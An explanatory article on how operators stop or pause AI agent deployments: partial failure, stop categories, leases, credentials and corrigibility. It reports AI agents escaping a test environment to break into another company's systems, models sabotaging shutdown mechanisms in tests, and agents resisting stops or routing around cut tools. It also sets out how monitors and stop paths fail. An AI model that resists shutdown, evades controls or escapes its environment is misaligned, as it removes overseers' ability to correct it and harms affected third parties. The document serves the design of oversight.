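# Stopping an AI deployment: operator shutdown and pause under partial failure, and the off-switch problem

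## What it means to stop an AI system

An AI deployment is running software in which a trained model takes part in an activity, such as answering customers, writing code or buying supplies. Stopping a deployment means ending or pausing that activity, either because a person orders it or because a limit that people set beforehand has been reached. The *operator* is the organisation or person who runs the deployment and holds its controls. *Affected people* are those who bear its effects, whether or not they use it or have a contract with the operator, and they usually hold none of its controls.

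The idea of controlling a machine through its power supply dates from the first years of computing. Alan Turing (1951) wondered in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He mentioned in passing "turning off the power at strategic moments" as one way to keep the machines subservient, but added that humanity ought to feel humbled even so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quoted this suggestion in *The Off-Switch Game* and asked how difficult it would be to carry out.

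The matter became urgent in 2026. Companies were giving models accounts and tools to act with, and in July, OpenAI agents escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

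### Model, program and deployment

A language model takes in text and produces more text. When an office assistant built on such a model sends an email, the model only outputs text requesting it. A second program, which has the login to the mail account, recognises the request and sends the email. An *agent* is a model together with the program that carries out its outputs.

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how societies halt dangerous technology, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that if a model produces text resisting its own shutdown, that text does nothing until a program executes it. The program is conventional software, and conventional measures will halt it whatever the model produces in the meantime. Someone can revoke a credential (a password or digital key), close an account or cut a connection.

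Stopping an AI system is complicated because the system is seldom one program on one machine. Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to order stock. An orchestrator, the program that drives the model, feeds it sales figures and reads its output. Several copies of a smaller program, called workers, log in to suppliers' websites with the wholesaler's credentials and place the orders. A queue holds the waiting orders. The agent gets price comparisons from a second agent, which another firm runs. Once an order reaches a supplier, the supplier's software books a lorry.

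The wholesaler may one day need to stop all of this activity, and switching off the model leaves most of it running. The workers keep submitting queued items to the suppliers' websites, the other firm's agent finishes its comparison, and the lorry sets out. As Perez describes such arrangements, the model's developer, the operator and the computing infrastructure provider can each stop a part, but none of them can stop the whole. So the point about conventional measures applies to each program separately, and it helps only an operator who knows which programs there are and can access them.

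### Throttling, isolating, pausing and shutting down

"Stop" can mean at least four different interventions, any of which the wholesaler might use on an agent that has started ordering too much.

| Intervention | What the operator does | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Caps the rate at which the program carries out actions | Ten orders an hour go out where hundreds did before |
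| Isolating | Cuts the agent off from accounts, networks or other agents | Suppliers' websites reject the agent's logins, while the agent goes on drafting orders |
| Pausing | Halts activity and keeps the state needed to resume or to investigate | Half-written orders and the queue stay on disk, and nothing moves |
| Shutting down | Ends the activity, with no expectation that it resumes from where it was | The processes end, and any later start is a fresh one |

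It matters which of these an operator has performed. Suppose the wholesaler's staff isolate the agent but believe they have shut it down. The agent keeps adding to its queue, and when somebody restores the connection a week later, the workers send the whole backlog at once. A pause also preserves the bad orders, so whoever resumes the work has to look through them first. Shutdown avoids that problem if staff also clear the queue, but it may destroy the record of what the agent was doing when it went wrong, which an investigator would want most.

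Throttling only slows the harm. It suits cases where the operator suspects a fault but is not sure, and where a full halt would itself cause harm.

None of the four kinds of stop affects an order that has already reached a supplier. More generally, Perez points out that a successful interruption does not undo what the system has done, and that a halted system can leave behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent.

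### Partial failure

When a single computer's operating system crashes, every application on it goes down too. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales contrast this with a distributed system, whose parts run on several machines and communicate over a network. In a distributed system, the link to one server may fail while all the processes and other links keep working. Engineers call this *partial failure*. For anyone who has to stop such a system, it also matters that no component can be sure which components are working.

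Suppose the wholesaler's agent runs as four workers under one controller. The agent starts ordering a hundred times the stock the business needs, and a manager presses "stop" on the dashboard. The controller sends a stop message to each worker. Three of them halt and confirm. The dashboard changes to "stopped" because it displays the last command sent, whether or not every worker has confirmed. But the network link between the controller and the fourth worker had failed ten minutes earlier. That worker can still reach the suppliers and its credentials are still valid, so it keeps sending orders.

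A better dashboard would wait for four confirmations and show "unknown" beside the fourth worker. That would be accurate, and the manager would still not know what was happening, because the silence has several explanations:

- The worker has crashed, in which case it is placing no orders.
- The worker did stop, and its confirmation got lost on the way back.
- The worker never received the message and is still ordering.

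Waiting does not resolve the uncertainty, because the operator cannot distinguish a slow reply from a lost one until the slow one arrives. The fourth worker has no sign of the shutdown either, since it has received no stop message, just as on any ordinary day. If its program treats silence as permission to continue, it keeps running.

*A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) counted partial failure among the hard problems of distributed computing, along with the lack of a central resource manager, a component in charge of all the others. The paper argued against the fashion for writing programs as though calling a distant machine were the same as making a call within one's own. A stop button encourages the same mistake. It looks like a light switch, but it works by sending a few messages to other machines, and any of those messages may fail to arrive.

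### Three questions that come apart

The simplest stop Perez discusses is the red button beside an escalator. The button halts the motor, the motor cannot interfere with it, and anyone present may press it in an emergency. For an AI deployment, each of these becomes a separate question: whether the operator can stop the deployment when parts of it or of the stopping mechanism have failed, whether the agent has reason to let someone stop it, and who is entitled to stop it.

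The events of June 2026 show that the means to stop an AI system can exist without agreement on who may use them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

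The stop worked, but it affected far more people than the order named. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process set out in statute, and it argued that the weakness behind the order was narrow and already known. Perez divides the question of entitlement into who may order a stop, what evidence justifies one, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Companies face the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the firm's chief information officer gets to stop AI that is embedded in the firm's business software.

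An agent's readiness to stop also leaves the other two questions open. In one documented case that Perez recounts, a stranger took the same display name as an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. It obeyed him, deleting its files, making him its administrator and shutting down. A test that checked only whether the agent resisted shutdown would have given it a perfect score. Readiness doesn't help with a broken link either, because the order to stop never reaches the agent on the wholesaler's fourth worker, however willing that agent is to obey.

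*The Law of Stop* describes a case in which someone is entitled to stop a system but lacks the means. An agent controls a connected oven and lets it overheat, and the only person present is a child who has no account and does not understand the system. Almost everyone would agree that the child is entitled to turn the oven off. But the oven has no mechanical switch like the escalator's, and stopping it requires permissions the child does not have.

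The question about the agent's reasons doesn't arise for an escalator, because a motor pursues no objective. An agent that pursues one will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off, so it may have reason to prevent that. This is the *off-switch problem*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled as a game between a robot and a human. Experimenters have since observed models sabotaging shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests. Perez is somewhat cautious about those results because the dilemmas are stylised, the models often give signs of suspecting a test, and the experiments show that the behaviour is possible but not that it is common. Even where it occurs, an operator who controls the program's credentials from outside may be able to halt the agent, so a deployment can be stoppable even if all its model produces is attempts to keep going.

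### Corrigible to whom

The usual word for an agent that accepts being stopped is *corrigible*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave it its technical sense: a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They asked four things of such a system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
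- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or changes itself.

This involves much more than complying with a stop button, and some later work addresses only that narrower problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of safety measures. It requires, among other things, that an agent should not try to prevent shutdown requests in circumstances that the specification must name. Referring to requests instead of a button suits a deployment like the wholesaler's, which has no single button. The paper also drops an earlier requirement, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that an agent should never try to cause its own shutdown. If an agent's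 actions would lead to catastrophe, it may not be bad for the agent to encourage people to stop it.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, gives the everyday meaning of a "corrigible" person as someone capable of being corrected or reformed. That meaning doesn't specify who does the correcting. When applied to an AI system, the word needs to specify this, just as "loyal" needs to specify to whom. A system is corrigible *to* a given person or group if it is disposed to accept correction from them, including shutdown, without interfering.

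The published definitions fill that second place without discussion. Soares and colleagues mention the programmers in all four of their conditions and let the creators judge what counts as a correction. *ARCHES* adds a gloss that the system must not work against its human operators. These may not be the same people. The wholesaler did not build the model it uses, and it and the developer might give the agent opposite instructions. Neither definition includes the supplier who receives a hundred times the usual order, or anyone else affected by what the agent does.

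The earlier cases look different once we specify whom the agent is corrigible to. The agent that obeyed a stranger was corrigible to anyone who displayed the owner's name. The agent that runs the oven may be fully corrigible to the account holder, who is out, but not at all to the child standing in front of the oven.

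## Deciding what must stop, how fast, and in what state

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can make it "come to a halt in a safe state". According to Perez, the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one. Perez also found no full answer in a survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Operators therefore have to write their own requirement, and they should do so before anyone builds the stop mechanism, because halting one worker takes different controls from halting a whole business.

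A requirement for the wholesaler's ordering agent might read:

- The stop covers the agent, its four workers and the queue, but not the wholesaler's customer-service chatbot.
- No worker sends an order more than five seconds after somebody presses the button or the agent passes its automatic limit.
- Afterwards, staff can see for every order whether a supplier has accepted it, and a clerk takes over the standing orders for care homes.
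- The agent sends nothing more until the purchasing manager has checked the open orders and approved a restart.

These lines specify the scope of the stop, its time limit, the safe state and the conditions for resuming. A *safe state* is the condition a system must reach when stopped so that the stop itself does no serious harm.

### How much to stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, uses the term *span of control* for the section of machinery that a particular stop button halts. The operator of an AI deployment can stop a single task, a single tool, an agent or the whole service. The wholesaler could drop one batch of orders, withdraw the agent's login to one supplier's website, stop the agent, or halt everything the company runs on the same model, including the chatbot.

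A narrow stop does less damage if it is a mistake. A *false stop* is one that takes effect when nobody entitled to order it wanted it, or when there was no hazard. If a false stop only delays one batch of orders, staff can reasonably press the button while they still have doubts. TechTarget, a trade publication, advises against halting an entire AI system over slight data drift or unplanned spending.

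Wide stops can also be hard to defend. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. As Perez recounts, a court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect, rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

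The main argument for a wide stop is that nobody has to diagnose the fault first. In 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country within days of the model's second crash, before anyone had established the cause. A narrow stop can also fail to contain the agent. Perez notes that when an operator cuts an agent's access to one tool, its program may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

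I would not expect either argument to win in general, because they apply to different states of knowledge.

Staff can just withdraw a supplier's login if they know it is the one causing trouble. When they know only that something is wrong, they should stop everything that could contain the fault and then release the parts they have cleared.

Somebody has to make this choice in advance. ISO requires a design that lets a person decide whether to press the button without considering the effects. A night-shift clerk facing six buttons of different scope would have to consider the effects of each. It is better to give the clerk one button with a fixed, fairly wide scope, and leave the narrower stops to automatic limits and specialists.

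Narrow stops also depend on how the system is built. If all four workers share one login, nobody can withdraw it from just one. Sometimes the operator has no narrow stop, as when Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends separating, where possible, the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model.

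### The three stop categories

Engineers who design industrial machines choose among three ways of stopping defined in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment. The machine column below follows Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the last column translates each way of stopping into software terms.

| Category | On a machine | In an AI deployment |
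|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the actuators at once | Revoke the agent's credentials and kill its processes immediately |
| 1 | Keep power on until the machine has stopped under control, then cut it | Take no new tasks, finish or reverse the current one, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Stop the machine under control and keep power on | Halt the agent but leave it logged in, with its work in memory |

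Actuators are the parts of a machine that produce motion, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders. An agent's nearest equivalents are the accounts and tools it acts through. Switching off only the model is like turning off the machine's controller and leaving its motors running.

Category 0 is the fastest and needs no action from the agent, but it can interrupt a transaction halfway. A supplier might have accepted an order that the wholesaler's stock system never recorded. Category 1 avoids this by allowing time to finish, so the operator must decide how long to wait. In Schneider Electric's summary, the power goes off once the machine has stopped, whereas wenglor's *Stop Category* describes disconnection after a time delay. For software, the delay should have a fixed maximum, because a frozen worker will never report that it has finished.

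According to wenglor, Category 2 is only for changes of operating mode and must not be used for shutdown when there is danger. The same restriction makes sense for agents, because a stray message or a software bug may be enough to restart one that is halted but still logged in. Category 2 would suit a ten-minute pause while staff load a new price list.

Sources differ slightly on the category of an emergency stop. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* assigns it to category 1, while wenglor also allows category 0. A summary of ISO 13850, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, leaves the choice to a risk assessment. For an agent, that assessment depends on whether a few more seconds of activity would do more harm than an unfinished transaction. If the agent is leaking customer records, category 0 is better. If it is transferring money and has debited one account but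 not yet credited the other, category 1 is probably better.

### From escalators to agents

Perez arranges stops into four kinds, using an escalator, a process plant, a railway and a distributed AI agent as the typical cases.

The escalator is the simplest case because the hazard is visible and stopping is generally safe. Even so, escalators can have two ways to stop. In Washington's metro, a "glide stop" for ordinary halts brought the steps to rest gradually, within 60 inches, while the emergency button stopped them immediately and could make riders fall.

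Operators and automatic systems must also shut down a process plant in a fixed order, because an abrupt halt may release the heat, pressure and reactive material that a running chemical reactor keeps under control. The wholesaler has a milder version of this problem. If it revokes the workers' logins first, it may be unable to cancel the orders they have just placed, so it needs a separate cancellation login that still works after the stop.

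On a railway, other people have to respond to the stop. A stationary train is in danger from the one behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rules sent the guard of a stopped train back at least three-quarters of a mile to lay small explosive charges on the rail, which would warn the next driver. If no signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. (A *lease*, a permission to act that expires unless somebody renews it, applies the same principle to software.)

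People who request a stop need to see a response. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Staff who press a stop button and see nothing change may start unplugging equipment at random. The requirement should specify what the dashboard shows within the first few seconds, including which worker processes have not confirmed the stop.

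With distributed agents, a stop may need to be safe, sequenced and coordinated. Perez identifies six places to apply it: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, their processors, and the power supply. Each has a weakness. For example, shutting down the program's server does not prevent somebody from starting the program elsewhere, and cutting the power may corrupt the logs.

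Perez adds that the agent may resist. This matters most for category 1, which gives the agent time to finish. The requirement should have a separate component revoke the credentials when that time is up, rather than rely on the agent to stop.

### When halting is the hazard

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Following railway instructions, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. Perez observes that the regulators' response concerned how to secure a train once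 it has stopped.

The train had been stationary for hours, but it was never in a safe state, because it stayed still only as long as an engine kept running. Likewise, an AI agent is not in a safe state if it stays halted only because a monitoring program keeps rejecting its requests. Restarting the monitor for routine maintenance may release the agent.

The safe state also depends on circumstances. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled to the roadside after a collision, dragging a pedestrian who was beneath it. Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but this car should have stayed where it was. After the incident, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars.

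In December 2025, Waymo vehicles stalled in the city during a power cut. Staying put would have been right for the Cruise car, but here it was the problem. Other drivers can usually get around one stationary car. A power cut affects many cars at once, and the same fallback may block streets when a whole fleet uses it.

An operator can look for such problems by asking a few questions about each activity the stop will interrupt:

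- What does the activity keep under control, and what happens an hour, a day and a week after it ends?
- What must keep working for the stopped system to stay stopped?
- In what circumstances would the usual fallback be the dangerous choice, and can the system detect them?
- What happens if every copy of the agent falls back at once?

Most of the wholesaler's orders can wait a day, but the care homes' food cannot, so under the sample requirement a clerk takes over those orders. In more serious cases, the safe state may need a person or a simpler program to take over immediately. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from desalination plants. Halting the agent would leave the plants down, and their capacity would take days to return.

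The stop must also leave other protections working. According to ISO, an emergency stop must not impair functions such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people. In a software deployment, the equivalents would include logging, fraud checks and the login used to cancel orders.

### A time budget

Suppose a fault sets the wholesaler's agent making four writes a second. A write is any action that changes a record outside the agent, such as placing an order. Before the last bad write takes effect, a monitor has to detect the fault, a person has to decide to stop, the command has to propagate to the workers, and requests already in flight have to arrive. The number of bad writes is:

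writes = rate × (detection + decision + propagation + time in flight)

The durations below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Interval | Duration | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 seconds | 240 |
| Human decision | 10 minutes | 2,400 |
| Propagation | 5 seconds | 20 |
| Actions in flight | 2 seconds | 8 |
| Total | 11 minutes 7 seconds | 2,668 |

The human decision accounts for 90 per cent of the total. Ten minutes is not especially pessimistic, since the manager has to notice the alert, open the dashboard and judge whether the orders are a fault or a seasonal rush. In February 2026, riders near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about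 two minutes. The time people take to act can therefore vary widely on one machine, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

Trained staff can lose time too if they misread an alarm. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem, but the cause was a chemical release that killed four workers.

TechTarget advises that a kill switch should deliver its commands and take effect in fractions of a second. In this example, cutting propagation from five seconds to half a second would prevent only 18 of the 2,668 writes. An automatic limit that stops the agent without waiting for a person would prevent 2,400. Of the remaining 268, 240 would occur before the monitor detected the fault. If it also did so in five seconds instead of sixty, the total would fall to 48, and faster propagation would become worthwhile.

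Automatic limits cause false stops, for instance when a real seasonal rush looks like a fault. One compromise is to let people overrule the stop but not delay it indefinitely. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that for its most severe monitoring alerts, the relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The pause should therefore happen even if nobody answers. But an agent making four writes a second can make 7,200 in 30 minutes, so the right limit depends on how fast the agent acts.

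The calculation can also start from the acceptable damage. If the wholesaler's staff can correct 500 wrong orders in a day, the whole process may take no more than 125 seconds. Detection, propagation and actions in flight use 67 of them, and the remaining 58 are unrealistically short for a person to decide overnight. Throttling the agent in advance to one write every two seconds would reduce the damage over the original eleven minutes to about 334 orders, and the manager could still take ten minutes to decide.

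The number of actions in flight is small only if the stop covers the queue. If 3,000 orders are waiting and the stop halts the orchestrator but not the workers, the workers will keep running for another twelve and a half minutes and place all 3,000 orders, more than in all the other intervals combined.

### Conditions for resuming

Under ISO's standard, an emergency stop remains in force until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not start the machine, which requires a separate action. In the wholesaler's case, restoring the workers' credentials should not make the workers resume the old queue.

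The requirement should also state what evidence justifies a restart. The US regulator required specified corrective actions on each 737 MAX before that aircraft could fly again. The return depended on proof that the risk had gone. As Perez points out, the grounding order had set no return date, and the return did not depend on completing the accident investigation. An operator can apply the same standard by reproducing the fault in a test copy and showing that the corrected version no longer has it. Waiting for a full explanation could take months, and a fixed date would bring the agent back even if nobody had repaired it.

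The NCSC tells organisations to work out before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. They should also work out in advance who can restart it. A manager whose sales targets suffer during the stop has a reason to approve the restart too early, so a second person should probably have to agree.

### Pause or shutdown

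A pause is usually the better choice when the operator expects to resume or still needs evidence of what went wrong. It also suits long tasks that would take a lot of time or compute to repeat. Shutdown is better when the saved state may be the problem. If an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's memory, resuming from that memory brings the instructions back. An operator should also choose shutdown when it cannot confirm that the agent is still paused.

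Because software can be copied, staff can save the agent's state for investigators, shut the agent down, and later start a clean version. This takes time, so if the agent is doing serious harm, staff have to revoke its credentials first.

For a pause to be useful, it must preserve:

- the queue, with each order marked as unsent, sent without confirmation, or confirmed
- the text the model was working from and the output it produced
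- the program's requests to other systems, with their replies and times
- the versions of the model, instructions and settings in use
- any tasks the agent had scheduled for later
- who or what triggered the stop, when, and why.

The orders sent without confirmation need the most care. If the workers resend them all, some suppliers will deliver twice, and if staff delete them all, some goods will never arrive. Somebody has to check them with the suppliers before the agent resumes.

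A pause should cut off the agent's access. A category 2 stop leaves a machine's power on, but an operator can save an agent's memory to disk while revoking its credentials. An emergency pause can therefore be a category 0 or category 1 stop that also keeps a record.

Saved work also goes out of date. After a weekend, prices will have changed, and staff may have bought some of the goods themselves. The requirement should set a maximum length for a pause, after which staff archive the record, clear the queue and treat the pause as a shutdown.

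## Building a stop that works when parts have failed

When the agent's orders start to multiply, the purchasing manager may first think to type "stop ordering" into its chat window. This will often work, but it can't satisfy the sample requirement because nobody can say in advance whether it will work or how long it will take.

The model's next output depends on the message and all the other text it is working from, which may include a long task description, pages from suppliers' websites and an earlier instruction to keep the shelves full. Most deployments also choose each word of the output partly at random, so the same message may halt the agent one day and fail the next. The model can't read the message while the program is waiting for a supplier's website to reply. The workers process orders already in the queue without calling the model, so the message doesn't stop those orders.

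The model's own behaviour may also interfere with a stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge for safety testing.

In its interim guidance of 20 August 2026, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, the NCSC similarly warns that the safety features developers build into models "can be bypassed" (quoted in Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). In higher-risk settings, the operator has to add protections around the agent.

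### A stop with fixed steps

A *deterministic stop* follows steps that people fix in advance, within a time limit that they also fix in advance, whatever the model outputs. For the wholesaler, it might look like this:

- At 0 seconds, the program that forwards orders to suppliers refuses all new ones.
- At 1 second, the login service revokes the workers' credentials.
- At 2 seconds, the servers end the orchestrator and the workers.
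- At 5 seconds, the dashboard lists every component that has not confirmed.

Each step starts at its set time, even if the previous one has not finished. Otherwise, one frozen component could hold up all the steps after it.

In a deterministic stop, the same order always starts the same steps, and staff know by the time limit which steps have finished. Components can still fail; if the login service is down when the manager presses the button, the credentials stay valid. The *stop path* consists of every component between the decision to stop and the end of the activity. Because the steps are always the same, engineers can examine this path and ask what happens if each component fails, which they can't do for a message to a model.

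The decision to trigger a stop may be much less predictable than the stop itself. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" and uses one AI system to monitor others. That monitor may miss a fault or raise a false alarm, but the steps that follow an alarm can still be deterministic.

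### Where a stop can act

Perez's six places to apply a stop range from the model to the power supply. The table below groups them by the controls an operator is likely to have, and adds credentials and the network. The times are rough and assume that each mechanism is working.

| Where the stop acts | Time to take effect | What it depends on | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Under a second | Every action passing through the gateway | The agent's planning, and requests the gateway has already forwarded |
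| Credentials | Seconds, or hours if a site accepts an old token | The login service, and a complete list of logins | Sessions already open, and actions that need no login |
| Network | Seconds | Control of every route out | Everything inside the boundary, and requests already outside it |
| Processes | Seconds | Access to each machine | Copies on other machines, and tasks scheduled elsewhere |
| Model access | Seconds | Whoever runs the model, or the key to it | Workers emptying the queue |
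| Power or chips | Immediate on site, up to days through a chip's licence | Physical access, or hardware installed beforehand | Copies in other buildings, and everything suppliers are doing |

A *tool gateway* is a program that forwards the agent's requests to the outside world. It gives the operator the fastest and most precise stop, provided nothing can bypass it. A worker that has a supplier's password can send orders to that supplier directly, so it is safer to keep all the passwords in the gateway. The gateway should also handle reading, so that a stop blocks reads as well as orders. As Heaton points out, fetching a web page may trigger a confirmation or a password reset at the other end. An agent can also leak private data by including it in the address of a page it requests.

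Revoking credentials works even if the operator has lost track of the machine a worker runs on. But many websites check a login once and then issue a token, a temporary pass that they accept until it expires. NHIMG's *What should teams do when AI agent access needs to be cut* warns that stored tokens and open tool access may outlast the decision to stop. Staff therefore have to end the sessions as well as revoke the credentials.

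They also need to know which logins exist. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises making a list before an incident that includes keys, service accounts and the tokens that one service uses to act for another. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that staff can tell which agent acted and switch off that one.

Some official advice may pay too little attention to identities and tokens. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies published practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. A security vendor's co-founder objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices list the model, the program around it, the host machine and the network as places to monitor, but omit identities and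 tokens. His company may benefit from that argument, but a token that still works after a shutdown is a real gap, because any other copy of the agent can use it.

For the network, Heaton reports that the NCSC distinguishes four levels of access:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no external access, and the model runs inside the same sealed environment.

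The wholesaler's agent needs level 2, since it has to reach suppliers. Staff can then cut it off by emptying the list. At level 1 they would have to block every route, including any they don't know about. They should also keep a separate connection for their own commands. If the network stop blocks that connection as well, they can't send the later steps.

The company an agent is contacting can also cut the connection. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC advises operators to make it easy for third parties to see whose agent is contacting them. A supplier that receives absurd orders could then call the wholesaler as well as block its account.

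Killing a process may not stop it for long, because servers often run a supervisor, a program that restarts whatever crashes. If staff kill the four workers, the supervisor may start four more within seconds, so staff first have to set it to keep zero workers running. Copies in other places cause the same problem on a larger scale. The trade publication A-Team Insight notes that a service spread over several cloud regions may route traffic away from a region that the authorities have disabled, and that copies of the model may restart elsewhere.

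If the operator cuts off access to the model, the program may switch to a second model. Many operators set up this fallback to avoid outages, and the stop has to disable it as well.

Someone has to be able to reach the machines to cut their power. An operator that rents computers in the cloud has to ask the provider, which can suspend the account or restrict its use of accelerators, the chips that run AI models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI computing, cloud providers can't reach machines on the customer's own premises, and customers can move to providers in less regulated countries.

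No row of the table covers everything, so an operator needs several kinds of stop. Heaton adds another reason to have several, because agents can discover weaknesses in their own controls. Having several stops helps only if they can fail separately. If the gateway, login service and dashboard all run in one cloud account, an outage there may disable all three while the workers keep running on other machines.

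### Why a stop message may never arrive

Every stop in the table begins with a command, which usually has to cross a network. Resending the command helps if the network loses one message in ten, but it can't stop the wholesaler's fourth worker, whose link to the controller has failed completely.

Confirmations don't solve this either. Suppose some fixed exchange of messages could guarantee that two machines agree on a stop, even though the network may lose any of the messages. Since the last message may be lost, the exchange must already work without it, so the machines can drop it. The same argument then applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages remain. But the machines can't agree on a stop without communicating, so no such exchange exists. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem.

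In practice, engineers set a timeout. If a worker has not replied within, say, ten seconds, the controller treats it as dead. The controller may be wrong, because there is no limit on how long a message can take on an overloaded network. With a short timeout, it will sometimes treat a slow worker as dead. A longer timeout delays the response to a real crash and doesn't rule out the same mistake.

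If the controller wrongly decides that the fourth worker has crashed and starts a replacement, two workers may send the same orders, and the stop path will have made the original problem worse.

### Permission that expires

The fourth worker keeps ordering because its program lets it continue when no message arrives. The remedy is to let a worker order only while it has recent permission.

Such a permission is called a lease. Suppose the controller gives each worker a 30-second lease, and each worker requests a renewal every ten seconds. To stop the workers, the controller refuses to renew their leases. The fourth worker can't receive the refusal, but it doesn't receive a renewal either, so its lease runs out.

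How long could this take? In the worst case, a worker has renewed its lease immediately before the manager presses the button. The lease lasts 30 seconds on the worker's clock. If the two clocks may differ in speed by 1 per cent, up to about 30.3 seconds may pass on the controller's clock. The worker may send one more order in the last instant, and a call to a supplier may take up to 5 seconds:

longest time = 30 × 1.01 + 5 = 35.3 seconds

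At four writes a second, the agent can start about 121 writes before its leases expire. The extra five seconds let the last writes finish, but no new ones start. If only the fourth worker is out of contact, and the workers share the load evenly, it can start about 30 writes. Without a lease, that worker would place 3,600 orders an hour until somebody noticed.

After 35.3 seconds, the controller still cannot determine whether the fourth worker has crashed, but a replacement can safely start because the worker is sending nothing in either case.

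The calculation rests on several assumptions that are easy to get wrong:

- The worker must count the 30 seconds from when it asks for the lease. If it starts counting when the reply arrives, a reply that takes a minute extends the lease by a minute.
- The worker's clock must keep running. If a cloud provider suspends the machine for an hour, its timer may stop too, and the worker may wake with 20 seconds apparently left.
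- The worker must not freeze between checking its lease and sending the order.
- A supplier must act on an order within five seconds or not at all. A worker that stops waiting for a reply has not cancelled its request, which may be sitting in the supplier's own queue.

The gateway can handle the frozen worker and the stopped clock by checking each lease against its own clock as the order passes through. Delays at the supplier are harder to handle. Each order should carry an expiry time if the supplier's website allows it.

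Under the sample requirement, no worker may send an order more than five seconds after someone presses the button. A 30-second lease doesn't meet that limit, and a lease short enough to meet it would expire during minor network trouble. The wholesaler should probably write two limits into the requirement: five seconds when the gateway is working, and about 35 seconds when only the lease is left to stop the workers.

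A longer lease allows more damage but tolerates a longer loss of contact. The table assumes that workers request renewal after a third of the lease and keep trying.

| Lease | Last write takes effect within | Writes started at four a second | Controller outage that healthy workers survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 | About 3 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 35.3 seconds | 121 | About 20 seconds |
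| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 8 seconds | 1,212 | About 3 minutes |
| 1 day | 24 hours 14 minutes | About 349,000 | About 16 hours |

Expiring logins use the same principle, with a website enforcing the expiry. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC recommended in May 2026 that organisations use temporary credentials and withdraw elevated access when a task ends. An operator usually can't make a supplier issue 30-second passwords, but it can keep the supplier's password in the gateway and give each worker a gateway pass that expires after 30 seconds.

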